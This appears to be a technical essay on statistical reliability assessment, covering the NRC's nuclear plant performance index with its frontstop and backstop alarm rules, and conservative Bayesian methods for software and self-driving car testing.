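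For failures of A alone, the frontstop therefore replaces the one-failure rule with the two-failure rule. This change removes nearly all the false alarms but lowers the chance of detecting a tenfold deterioration within a period from 39% to 9%.

The cap had to be below one millionth so that a single failure would not raise an alarm by itself, and at least half a millionth so that two significant failures would. The NRC chose half a millionth partly because it leaves about half the alarm level for the repair, so downtime can still raise an alarm after one failure. This value also matches the agency's existing limit for a small increase in risk when a plant extends a permitted repair time.

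This margin is small for A. After one capped failure, about 18 hours of extra downtime in three years would bring the index to the alarm level. The NRC's simulations assume that every repair takes 36 hours, which would add 1.4 millionths to A's index. One failure of A would therefore still raise an alarm unless staff repaired the valve in about half that time.

The upper limit on the cap also creates a jump, because a failure worth 9.9 millionths counts as 0.5 while one worth 10.1 counts in full. If the dangerous event in the worked system happened once in 100 years, one failure of A would add 18 millionths and take the index past its second alarm level of ten. No single failure in the trial added that much, but the NRC could not rule one out at other plants.

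### The backstop

The *backstop* deals with the opposite problem, a highly redundant system whose components can fail many times without changing the index. It raises an alarm when the total number of failures of one type of component in one system over three years is improbably high, whatever their calculated risk. The NRC was concerned that the failures might share a hidden cause, and that outsiders would distrust an indicator that ignored large numbers of failures.

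To decide what is improbable, the NRC needed to know how much failure rates vary. It estimated each plant's rates for 14 combinations of equipment and failure type in two three-year periods, then divided each estimate by the industry average. Of the 2,388 results, 30 were more than five times the average. The NRC called these degraded and the rest normal, which puts the chance of degraded equipment at 1.26%. The true figure may be higher, because the method pulls each plant's estimate towards the average.

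The backstop is the smallest number of failures that meets two conditions:

- The chance that the equipment is normal and still reaches that number is at most 1%.
- At most 5% of the alarms are false.

(The appendix also prints a formula for the first chance that includes all degraded equipment. Taken literally, it could never give 1% or less, so the definition in words is the one to use.)

A simplified version for A shows how the second condition works. In it, A is at its baseline with probability 98.74% and ten times worse with probability 1.26%.

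| Failures of A that raise an alarm | False alarms per million periods | True alarms per million periods | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48,200 | 4,960 | 91% |
| 2 | 1,170 | 1,120 | 51% |
| 3 | 19 | 174 | 10% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 20 | 1% |

Nine out of ten alarms under the one-failure rule are false, even though its false-alarm rate is only 4.9%, because deterioration is rare. The share of alarms that are false first drops below 5% at four failures, so A's backstop is four.

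The NRC used the full range of its estimates instead of two values. The second condition determined the backstop in every case, and the results for the trial plants lay close to a straight line:

Backstop = 4.65 × (expected failures in three years) + 4.2, rounded to the nearest whole number

For A, with 0.05 expected failures, this gives 4.4, which also rounds to four. The backstop makes no difference to A, because the index raises an alarm after two failures even with the frontstop.

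For B and C together, with one expected failure, the line gives 8.85, which rounds up to nine failures. Nine failures would add 1.08 millionths to the index, but A's clean record would subtract 0.09 and leave the total just below the alarm level. The backstop would raise the alarm because it excludes A's record.

The two-value version sets the pumps' backstop at six failures instead of nine. Much of the difference comes from the NRC's broad definition of normal. Under that definition, an alarm about a pair of pumps four times worse than average counts as false, so the backstop has to be high enough to make such alarms rare. But if both pumps were four times worse, the accident frequency would rise by 1.5 millionths a year, which is more than the first alarm level. The nine-failure rule would detect this in only about 2% of periods, though it would detect a tenfold deterioration of both pumps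 in 68%.

The backstop matters most in the version of the worked system with three redundant pumps, where the index would rise by only about 0.3 millionths even if all three failed constantly. The backstop would raise an alarm after 11 failures across the three pumps.

At the San Onofre 2 reactor, salt-water pumps failed six times in two years, but the cooling-water index was still −0.10 millionths, slightly better than baseline. The backstop for those pumps was seven failures, so one more would have raised an alarm. Diesels at Hope Creek also failed six times, when about two failures were expected. A normal system would have six or more failures in fewer than 2% of periods, but six was still well below the diesels' backstop of 13 or 14.

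The NRC also considered a short-term limit of four failures in six months, so that a sudden run of failures would raise an alarm even if it did not reach the three-year limit. It left this as an option and made no recommendation. Salem 1's four diesel failures in one quarter would have raised an alarm under the short-term limit.

### How often alarms would occur

The NRC simulated 3,400 three-year records for the trial plants, assuming that equipment would keep performing as it had from 1999 to 2001. The next table shows the share of indices, calculated with the plants' own risk models, that fell between the first and second alarm levels.

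| Rule | Without common-cause failures in the weights | With them |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3.4% | 4.4% |
| Frontstop | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Frontstop and backstop | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The frontstop removes nearly two-fifths of the alarms, and the backstop adds very few. With both corrections and common-cause failures included, a further 0.16% of indices pass the second alarm level, where the frontstop removes no alarms. The country had 103 plants at the time, with five indices each. If they all behaved like the trial plants, about 15 indices would be above the first level at any time and about one above the second, even without a general decline in performance.

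Some of those alarms would be justified, because the simulation draws each failure probability from the constrained prior, which makes some of the simulated equipment worse than average. For A, this variation raises the chance of two or more failures from 0.12% to about 0.3%. The table therefore estimates how many alarms to expect, but the share of false ones remains unknown.

The simulations also don't estimate how often the corrected index would miss deterioration, because they assume none occurs. The NRC's earlier study of the constrained prior did include degraded equipment, but it predates the frontstop. For a component like A, the frontstop's main drawback is missed deterioration, so the simulations show its benefit but not that drawback.

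### Comparing the index with inspectors' findings

The NRC also compared the index with its inspectors' ratings of 77 component failures at the trial plants between 2000 and 2002. Eight of the failures coincided with an index above its first alarm level when the frontstop was left out, but only two did when it was included. The inspectors also rated two failures above the lowest level of significance, but not the same two.

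| Plant | Failures in three years | Expected | Index with frontstop | Inspectors' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braidwood 1 | 3 of a diesel-driven feedwater pump | about 1 | Alarm | Very low significance |
| Hope Creek | 3 of high-pressure injection valves | far below 1 | Alarm | None |
| Millstone 2 | 1 of a steam-driven feedwater pump | about 0.5 | No alarm | Significant |
| Salem 1 | 4 of emergency diesels | 2.3 | Just below the alarm level | One failure significant |

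The index averages performance over three years, while the inspectors estimate how much one event raised the risk. That estimate depends heavily on how long the equipment was out of order. At Salem, they counted a single diesel as out of order for 283 hours. At Hope Creek, they made no assessment, apparently because nobody considered the valve failures the plant's fault.

The inspectors' four other significant findings about the monitored systems in those years concerned the Surry piston rings and the Prairie Island power supply, which are outside the index's scope. The index with the frontstop therefore flagged none of the six significant findings.

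The NRC concluded that the index consistently measured system performance better than the indicators it was meant to replace. But the comparison can't establish how accurate the index is, because no third source showed which equipment had deteriorated. Inspection reports mentioned a risk evaluation for only 16 of the 77 failures, and the NRC grouped the other 61 with the failures of low significance.

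The trial contains a good example of what the frontstop is for. At Palo Verde 2, one pump failure put the index at 3.0 millionths, and the frontstop reduced it to about 0.4 millionths. The expected number of failures in that system over three years was 0.4, so a normal system would have at least one failure in a third of all three-year periods.

### Leaving single failures to inspectors

The industry's draft rules instead excluded systems with invalid indicators from the index and left them to inspectors, because there were too few tests to distinguish normal from degraded performance.

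The calculations for A support this view. No threshold works well with 50 demands, and the frontstop only reduces one error by increasing the other. An inspector can examine the failed valve and find out whether the cause was a random defect or a worn part that will fail again, which the count can't show. Investigating every failure would also lead to few unnecessary investigations, because with three-year periods a normal A fails only about once in 60 years.

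On the other hand, inspection relies on judgement, and the NRC wanted consistent results that it could show the public. Excluding the affected systems would also have removed some of the most important equipment from the index.

The choice matters more because, under the 2002 plan, the index alone would determine the significance of any event with no more than one failed component. Inspectors would evaluate the risk themselves only for more complicated events. A single failure of A followed by a quick repair would count as normal performance, and nobody would evaluate its risk separately.

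For components like A, it would be better to keep the frontstop for the public rating and still require an investigation after every failure. Even then, the investigation would often come too late, because a valve that has become ten times worse will more often than not get through a period without failing.

### The index after the trial

In *Draft NUREG-XXXX* (2004), a letter to the NRC's chairman, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the index "substantially superior" to the old indicators. It asked the agency to carry out all six of the staff's recommendations, including the frontstop and the backstop, but did not discuss either separately.

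The index was in regular use by 2013. The Nuclear Energy Institute guideline that took effect that October has an appendix on calculating the index and "Component Performance Limits", which, judging by their name, seem to be some form of the backstop. It also includes a table of common-cause adjustments for individual plants, as the NRC staff had recommended.

The rules kept changing after the index came into use. The 2013 edition of the guideline incorporates rulings on when repaired equipment counts as back in service, what counts as a diesel's failure to run, and how a plant may revise its baseline for downtime. Any of these rulings can move an index closer to or further from its alarm level even when the equipment hasn't changed, so analysts need to recalculate the rates of false alarms and missed deterioration whenever the rules change.

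## What a long run without failures can show

Valve A faces too few demands in a period for any alarm rule to work well. Software is easier to test at length because a developer can run it on simulated demands, and it may build up a long record without a failure. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 30,000 demands without a failure to have 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 0.0001. At 50 demands per period, valve A would need 600 periods to reach that number. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives 0.0001 as the target for the hardwired back-up protection at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station.

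The number of demands needed is inversely proportional to the target, so a target of 0.00001 takes 300,000 demands. A system that is better than the target can also fail such a test. If its true failure probability is 0.00005, half the Sizewell target, it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 demands without a failure. A system ten times better than the target has a 74% chance.

### Why testing alone cannot establish very low rates

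For a target of one failure in a billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of running a single copy. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot quantify the reliability of life-critical software because they require an impractical amount of testing. They also rejected two apparent ways around the problem.

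The first is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates the trend in failures as developers find and fix faults. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied eight such models to 51 months of data on Waymo's self-driving cars, during which control passed to the human driver 528 times. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a median distance of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next takeover. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for deciding whether a car is safe. If the latest update has made the car worse, the forecast won't change until the next failure.

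The other is to have separate teams write two versions of a program, so that the system fails only if both versions do. If each version fails once in 10,000 demands and they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 million. But Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low rates. To show that the versions fail together this rarely, a tester would have to watch the pair for about 300 million demands, as many as it takes to test the whole system directly.

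Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that some systems need such high reliability that failure-free testing alone cannot feasibly give enough confidence in them, as summarised in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest". The systems may still be safe, since a program might fail less than once in a billion hours even if nobody could show it by testing.

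Kalra and Paddock (2016), in a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. US drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues report RAND's result that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars were actually 20% safer, RAND calculated that they would have to drive 4.97 billion miles to show that they were safer. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 54 fatalities and the cars about 43, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant. By 2020, Waymo had driven just over 20 million miles on public roads.

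### Finding the worst prior that fits the evidence

Assessors usually have other evidence besides tests. They may know that a protection program is short and that engineers have checked it against its specification. A prior can take this into account, but when there are no failures the answer depends heavily on the prior's exact shape, which nobody can fully justify. *Conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, therefore doesn't require a complete prior. It has three steps:

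1. State only the beliefs that the evidence supports. For example, an assessor might be 70% confident that the program has no faults, so that its failure probability p is zero, and have no view about how the other 30% is distributed.
2. Search all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim.
3. Report that lowest confidence.

Suppose a program has handled n independent demands without failing, and the claim is that p, its probability of failure per demand, is at most b. Bayes' theorem weights each possible value of p by its prior probability times (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failures in n demands. The posterior confidence in the claim is the total weight of the values up to b divided by the total weight of all values.

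Let θ be the prior confidence that the program is fault-free. A fault-free program always produces a clean record, so this part has weight θ. The remaining 1 − θ can go anywhere above zero. Any of it at or below b would support the claim, so the worst prior puts all of it above b. There, the chance of a clean record is greatest for the smallest p, so the worst place is just above b. The worst prior therefore has only two points, zero and b:

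Confidence in b ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

The assessor doesn't have to believe that p is one of these two values. No other prior that fits the stated belief gives a lower confidence, so the result holds whatever the true shape of the prior.

The formula is easier to interpret as odds. The assessor starts with odds of θ to 1 − θ, and each successful demand multiplies them by 1/(1 − b). With b = 0.0001, 10,000 successes multiply the odds by about 2.7. An assessor with θ = 0.9 starts at 9 to 1 and only has to roughly double those odds to reach 95% confidence, which is 19 to 1.

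| Prior confidence that the program is fault-free | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence in 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51,400 |
| 0.5 | 29,400 |
| 0.7 | 21,000 |
| 0.9 | 7,500 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

The method requires fewer demands than the classical 30,000 only if θ is above about 0.49. The Bayesian and classical figures aren't directly comparable, though, because only the Bayesian 95% is a probability that the system meets the target.

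A valve wears out, so nobody can claim that its failure probability is zero. The assessor can instead state a confidence θ that p is no higher than some engineering goal ε. The worst prior then puts θ at ε and the rest just above b:

Confidence in b ≥ θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n)

Suppose industry data justify 90% confidence that A's failure probability is at most 0.001. If A then completes one period of 50 demands without a failure, we can be at least 93% confident that the probability is below 0.01. Reaching 95% confidence takes 83 failure-free demands, compared with 299 for the classical bound. No number of failure-free demands can support a bound below 0.001, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower values.

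The worst prior also depends on the question. To calculate an accident frequency, an analyst needs the expected failure probability, not the confidence in a bound. With θ = 0.7 and 21,000 demands without a failure, the prior with points at zero and 0.0001 gives an expected failure probability of 0.0000050. The worst prior for the expected value has its second point at about 0.000054 and gives 0.0000066, about a third more. But under this prior, p is certain to be below 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another makes the result too optimistic.

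### From 275 million miles to 69 million, or 476 million

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's question. They assume that a manufacturer aims to make its cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and that an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that it has succeeded. To show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, the manufacturer must then drive them 69 million miles without a fatality, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor is only 10% confident before testing, the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

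Less demanding targets require mileage that is easy to achieve. Zhao and colleagues also consider industrial or agricultural vehicles in restricted areas, with a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. To show that such a vehicle fails less than once in 1,000 miles, the formula requires about 830 failure-free miles if the prior confidence is 90%, compared with about 3,000 for the classical method.

The next table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence in three claims. The conservative column assumes 90% prior confidence in the goal.

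| Claimed limit, fatalities per 100 million miles | Fatalities so far | Classical method | Uniform prior | Conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 0 | 275 million | 275 million | 69 million |
| 0.412 | 1 | 243 million | 1.15 billion | 3.88 billion |
| 0.872 | 43 | 4.97 billion | 6.40 billion | 78.9 billion |

The classical figures in the last two rows are answers to easier questions than the other figures. The 243 million miles is the distance in which one fatality would be expected at the claimed limit. For an exact 95% upper bound to meet that limit after one fatality, the cars would need 1.15 billion miles, the same as with the uniform prior. RAND's 4.97 billion miles with 43 fatalities are enough to show that the cars are safer than human drivers, but not that they are at least 20% safer. The conservative figures are still much higher than those from the uniform prior. With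 43 fatalities in 78.9 billion miles, the observed rate would be a sixteenth of the claimed limit.

With no fatalities, the conservative formula requires fewer miles than the exact classical method to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers, but after a single fatality it requires more. Its requirement rises from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while the classical requirement rises from 275 million to about 435 million.

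The reason is that the assessor's 90% covers every fatality rate from the goal down to the lowest physically possible rate. A car at that lowest rate would be extremely unlikely to have had a fatality, so the worst prior puts the whole 90% there. Zhao and colleagues set this minimum at one fatality in 10^15 miles, to allow for unavoidable events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. With a minimum of one in 10^12 miles, the requirement after one fatality would be about 920 million miles, and with a minimum of zero, no mileage would be enough. The minimum has no effect on the result before the fatality.

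Zhao and colleagues defend the high figures in the interest of public safety, but a requirement that depends so strongly on a barely known minimum is hard to use. If an assessor can justify some confidence that the rate lies in a narrower range, for example between a tenth of the goal and the goal, they should state that confidence before testing begins.

The study also considers a car that moves to a new city or receives a new version of its software after 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the change has not made the car less safe, the car needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs 19 million more miles. With 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice the 69 million needed to assess it from scratch. However, starting from scratch requires 90% confidence that the changed car itself meets the goal, which is a stronger belief than 80% confidence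 that it is no worse than before.

### When one success makes the next more likely

These calculations assume that trials are independent, but failures can cluster. One failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause more, or a car can make several mistakes in a row when conditions suddenly change. Successes can also cluster, for instance because the test inputs happen to be easy or the software that checks the answers misses failures.

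Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by adding a second unknown, λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. If λ equals p, successive trials are independent, and if it is higher, failures and successes cluster. If λ = 1, every trial has the same result as the first, so a program with p = 0.0001 has a 99.99% chance of passing every trial, however many are run.

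Let φ be the assessor's prior probability that trials are positively correlated. For a program that may be fault-free, the worst prior puts φ at this extreme, with p just above b:

Confidence in b ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − b)^n + φ(1 − b))

As n grows, the middle term in the denominator shrinks to zero but the last term doesn't change, so the confidence cannot exceed θ / (θ + (1 − b)φ). The table shows how many failure-free demands the formula requires for 95% confidence in 0.0001.

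| Prior probability of positive correlation | 70% confident of no faults | 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21,000 | 7,500 |
| 1% | 23,800 | 8,800 |
| 3% | 36,700 | 13,900 |
| 5% | never | never |

A 1% doubt about independence makes little difference, but with a 5% doubt, no number of tests of the same kind can give 95% confidence. To reach it, the assessor has to reduce the doubt, for example by checking that the inputs follow the operational profile and by deliberately introducing failures to see whether the checking software catches them.

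If the program can't be fault-free, a long clean record eventually lowers the worst-case confidence. Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that p is at most 0.00001 and gives positive correlation a 1% probability. The worst-case confidence that p is at most 0.0001 peaks at 97.5% after about 55,000 demands, then falls to 91% at 200,000 and 34% at 500,000. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands would probably have failed by then, so the clean record becomes stronger evidence that something is wrong with the tests.

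A much better program would also explain the record, but the assessor in this example has stated no belief about values of p below 0.00001. Specifying the whole distribution of p delays the decline in confidence but doesn't prevent it. Salako and Zhao prove that the confidence still tends to zero for any continuous prior if there is some chance of positive correlation.

Even very small doubts about independence can matter. In one example from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 tests without a failure give 99% confidence that p is below 0.000047 if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% prior probability of positive correlation, the same record only supports a bound of 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Doubts about negative correlation, where a failure makes the next trial more likely to succeed, have almost no effect on the bound from a failure-free record.

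A few failures can be better evidence than none. If the first trial decided all the others, every trial would have the same result, so one early failure followed by a long run of successes rules out this explanation, the most damaging one. The worst-case confidence can then approach 100%, although each failure greatly increases the number of trials required. It cannot approach 100% if the assessor's initial doubt about independence is too strong. For example, if all the failures are isolated and φ is at least as large as θ, the worst-case confidence stays at zero.

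The model links each trial only to the one before and assumes that the correlation never changes. It would miss, for instance, failures that recur every winter or a dependence that an update introduces.

### Counting on after a failure

When software fails a test, developers often fix the fault and start a new count. Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the fix made no difference is more cautious. They used a uniform prior to calculate how many test demands this approach would require.

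Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, repeated the calculation for the worst prior, using as their measure the probability that the next m demands will all succeed. The assessor divides the possible values of p into ranges and assigns a probability to each, and the method finds the worst position for that probability within each range.

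They show that two ranges for p, the probability of failure per demand, are not enough once a failure has occurred. The worst-case prior puts all the lower range's probability at p = 0, which the failure rules out, and all the upper range's probability very close to p = 1. The worst-case probability of future success is then zero, no matter how many demands have succeeded. To avoid this, the assessor has to justify some probability for a middle range, in which the software is very reliable but not perfect.

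The table below gives the total number of demands needed for a 99% probability that the next 46 will succeed. The middle range starts at 0.000001 and ends at a different value in each of the two conservative columns.

| Failures | Uniform prior | Worst prior, middle range up to 0.0001 | Worst prior, middle range up to 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
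| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |
| 4 | 23,107 | 123,607 | 134,304 |

The worst prior requires five to ten times as many demands as the uniform prior, partly because the beliefs in this example are very weak. Salako and Muhammad took the probability of each range from the uniform prior, so at least 99.99% of the probability lies above the middle range, where the method can put it in the most damaging place. An assessor of real protection software would normally start with more confidence.

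Strong confidence that the software is fault-free doesn't help after a failure, because the failure shows that there is a fault. In another example, an assessor is 90% confident that there are no faults and gives most of the remaining probability to values of p below 0.00001. After one failure, the worst-case probability that the next 10,000 demands will all succeed can't rise above 90.5%, however many successes follow. If the bound on p is 0.001 instead, that maximum is 0.0045%. The assessor's beliefs about how often faulty software would fail therefore matter even if a fault seems unlikely.

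### Whether anyone can justify the prior belief

The main objection to the method is that it reduces the driving required by relying on a prior belief that nobody can verify. With θ = 0.9, the prior odds are already 9 to 1, so the tests only have to raise them by a factor of about two to reach the required 19 to 1. A manufacturer that wanted to avoid 200 million miles of driving would have a strong incentive to claim 90% confidence.

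Zhao and colleagues reply that the belief should come from evidence. An assessor can ask what fraction of similar systems that passed the same checks later proved free of safety faults, then lower that figure to allow for doubts about the data. Failure-free simulation can raise it. Their argument relies on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. They don't expect anyone to prove that the car's more complex machine-learning software is correct. The argument works only if the subsystem can prevent the accidents in question, and even a perfectly reliable emergency stop can't do so if the car fails to recognise that it should stop.

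An assessor would also need extensive historical evidence. To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of similar systems are fault-free, they would need 29 past systems, all fault-free. Each would need a long operating record, because the assessor could not tell a fault-free system from one that rarely fails using a short record.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that justifying strong enough beliefs for self-driving cars was "an unsolved problem", and the longer version of the study a year later still says that it requires investigation. Salako and Muhammad add that for extremely strict targets, the stated beliefs will inevitably strongly influence the result.

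The reply is convincing as a comparison with ordinary Bayesian methods, which need the same kind of belief and many further assumptions about the prior's shape, but it doesn't answer the objection to θ itself. An assessor can avoid choosing a value by reporting how high θ would have to be for the claim to hold. For 95% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is at most 0.0001, assuming independent trials, θ would have to be at least 0.88 after 10,000 failure-free demands, 0.72 after 20,000 and 0.49 after 30,000. A regulator can then decide whether the evidence from design and verification justifies a θ that high, and ask for more testing if it doesn't.

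## Borrowing evidence from similar systems, earlier versions and near misses

Assessors can't use a system's own tests to justify the prior beliefs that conservative Bayesian inference requires, so they need other evidence. They can pool the records of similar systems, carry over the record of an earlier version, or count events that nearly caused an accident. All of these add data, but the result depends on how closely the other cases resemble the system being assessed.

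### Pooling valve A with other valves

A *hierarchical model* gives each system its own failure probability but assumes that all these probabilities come from a common distribution. Suppose that distribution is a beta with mean μ and parameters μν and (1 − μ)ν, where a larger ν means that the systems are more alike. A system with k failures in n demands then has the estimate

(k + μν) / (n + ν)

The group's evidence therefore counts as ν extra demands. With the constrained prior, the choice of mean fixes ν. A hierarchical model instead estimates it from how much the group's records differ from one another.

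Suppose A has had no failures in 50 demands, and engineers find the records of five valves of the same design that handle clean water. Each had 1,000 demands, and they failed 0, 0, 1, 1 and 3 times, a mean failure probability of 0.001. If all five had exactly that probability, the counts would have a variance of about 1, but the actual variance is 1.5. The excess determines ν, because for valves with n demands each,

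Variance of the counts = nμ(1 − μ) × [1 + (n − 1)/(ν + 1)]

Here ν is about 1,990. Five more valves of this design handle river water, and they failed 0, 2, 6, 12 and 30 times in 1,000 demands each.

| Comparison group | Group mean | ν | Estimate for A after no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-water valves | 0.001 | 1,990 | 0.00098 | 0.0015 |
| River-water valves | 0.01 | 72 | 0.0059 | 0.014 |
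| All ten | 0.0055 | 65 | 0.0031 | 0.012 |

A's observed failure fraction is zero, so using either group's data raises the estimate towards that group's mean. Switching from the clean-water group to the river-water group raises the estimate sixfold and the accident frequency from 1.1 to 6.0 per million years. The clean-water valves are so alike that A's own record has a weight of only 2%, compared with 41% in the river-water group. With the clean-water group, even a failure of A would barely change the estimate.

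A's record doesn't show which group is the right comparison, because a clean-water valve would get through 50 demands without a failure about 95% of the time and a river-water valve about 68% of the time. The engineers have to choose based on the water A handles. Merging the groups avoids the choice, but the merged mean doesn't describe either kind of valve.

This calculation is an *empirical Bayes* method, because it estimates μ and ν from the group and then treats them as known. This is risky with only five valves. If the valve with three failures had failed only once, the counts would vary less than chance alone predicts, and the method would treat the valves as identical. A full hierarchical model puts priors on μ and ν, so its answer includes the uncertainty in both.

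Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, object that few assessors can state their beliefs about such parameters. They also doubt that software systems are often similar enough to pool, since even protection systems with the same purpose may differ significantly between industries.

### Which rockets resemble a new rocket

New rockets have the same problem as valve A, with even fewer data. After five successful launches, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure probability is still 0.45. *Probability of infancy problems for space launch vehicles* (Guikema and Paté-Cornell, 2005) therefore combines Bayesian and frequentist methods to estimate how often rockets fail in their first five launches.

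A new rocket's early flights should be compared with the early flights of other rockets. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets have failed significantly more often in early flights than risk analyses predicted. The analyses typically described a mature rocket, one in which testing and flight experience had already removed many causes of failure. The Aerospace Corporation found the same pattern in more than 800 US and European launches, where a rocket family's experience was one of the strongest influences on its reliability.

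The first flights of all rockets aren't a suitable group either, because the earliest designers hardly knew how to build a rocket. An article in The Space Review recommends using the first flights of new vehicles since 1980, and says the US Federal Aviation Administration and Air Force accept this approach. But "new vehicle" still has to be defined. Few rockets are new in every part, so a strict definition leaves few flights to count. Loosening it adds rockets whose designers had already fixed their early faults.

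### Why the old system's distribution is an optimistic prior

Suppose engineers replace valve A with a model that is certainly no worse. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the distribution for A's failure probability as the prior for the new valve is optimistic once the new valve has passed some tests, even though this prior gives no credit for any improvement.

Before any tests, the worst case is that the new valve is only as good as the old one, so the two distributions are the same. The difference appears in the cases where the old valve was very bad. The copied prior makes the new valve equally bad in those cases, and a clean test record soon rules them out, shifting their probability to much better values. But the new valve could instead be moderately bad in those cases, which is still no worse than the old one. It would then survive the tests and keep the expected failure probability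 high.

The worst prior therefore matches the old distribution up to a threshold and puts all the remaining probability at the threshold. For n failure-free demands, the threshold is about 1/n above the resulting estimate. The next table applies this to valve A, with the constrained prior as the old distribution.

| Failure-free demands on the new valve | Estimate with the old distribution as prior | Worst-case estimate |
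|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.00091 | 0.00091 |
| 500 | 0.00050 | 0.00052 |
| 5,000 | 0.000091 | 0.00014 |

Using the old distribution as the prior does no harm for a valve with 50 demands, but it can for software with a long test record. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues with a similar old distribution, the worst-case estimate after 100,000 failure-free demands is 0.000026, about three times the estimate from the copied prior.

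These results assume the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one. If the assessor is only 90% confident and knows that the old system's failure probability was 0.001, the worst-case estimate before testing is 0.10, because the new system might fail every time. Tests soon rule that out, but with 90% confidence the worst-case estimate can't fall below the 10th percentile of the old system's distribution, however many tests the new system passes. For the constrained prior used for valve A, that limit is about 0.000016. The worst prior assigns the 10% doubt to the cases where the old system's failure probability was lowest, so the assessor gets no benefit from those cases.

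This limit disappears if the assessor believes the old system may have been fault-free. Suppose the assessor is 50% confident that it was and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. The probability that both are true is then at least 40%, and if both are true, the new system is fault-free too. If the assessor is also 99% sure that the old system's failure probability was below 0.001, the worst-case estimate after 10,000 failure-free demands is 0.000037. Without the belief that the old system may have been fault-free, the estimate would stay at 0.001.

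Regulators already use arguments that a new or changed system is no worse than an existing one. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French law requires that changes to railways leave them at least as safe overall. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone put a number on their confidence in such an argument. For a bug fix, they suggest 50% as a cautious value for the confidence that the system is no worse, since fixes help more often than they do harm. Even a more reliable component can make a system worse if its specification is wrong.

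The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its environment changes. Engineers wrongly believed that the Ariane 5 rocket would demand no more of its inertial platform, which tracks motion, than Ariane 4 had. They reused the Ariane 4 platform, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much evidence from an old setting adds when a self-driving car moves to an easier one, where 9% of situations are adverse instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that the car is no worse in the easier setting. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the worst-case confidence in the car's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it to about 89.9%, close to the maximum that old evidence can provide.

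### Past safe operation and past products

A system's own safe operation can also justify a gradual increase in its use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed *confidence bootstrapping* in 2022. It links each stage of a self-driving car's deployment to a worst-case probability that the next stretch of driving will be failure-free. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the aim as containing the risk early while safe driving gradually improves the prediction.

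The worst-case method of the previous section shows why this works. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the car's software is fault-free, and the car has completed n independent trips safely. The chance that the next trips are all safe is then at least 99.6% for n/10 trips, 97.4% for n trips and 92.7% for 10n trips. An operator who wants to stay above 99% can therefore expand only in small steps, each a fraction of the record so far. The first trips have no earlier record to support them, so the worst-case chance that they are safe is only 90%.

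That initial 90% might come from the developer's earlier products. *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2018) treats each new program as a random draw from all the programs that a development process could produce. The probability of perfection is then the share of draws that would never fail. An assessor can learn about this share from earlier products for similar problems, if they have long operating records.

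Even a modest probability of perfection is valuable in a system with two channels, either of which is enough. If channel A fails with a known probability and channel B is so simple that it may be perfect,

Probability that both fail ≤ (failure probability of A) × (probability that B is imperfect)

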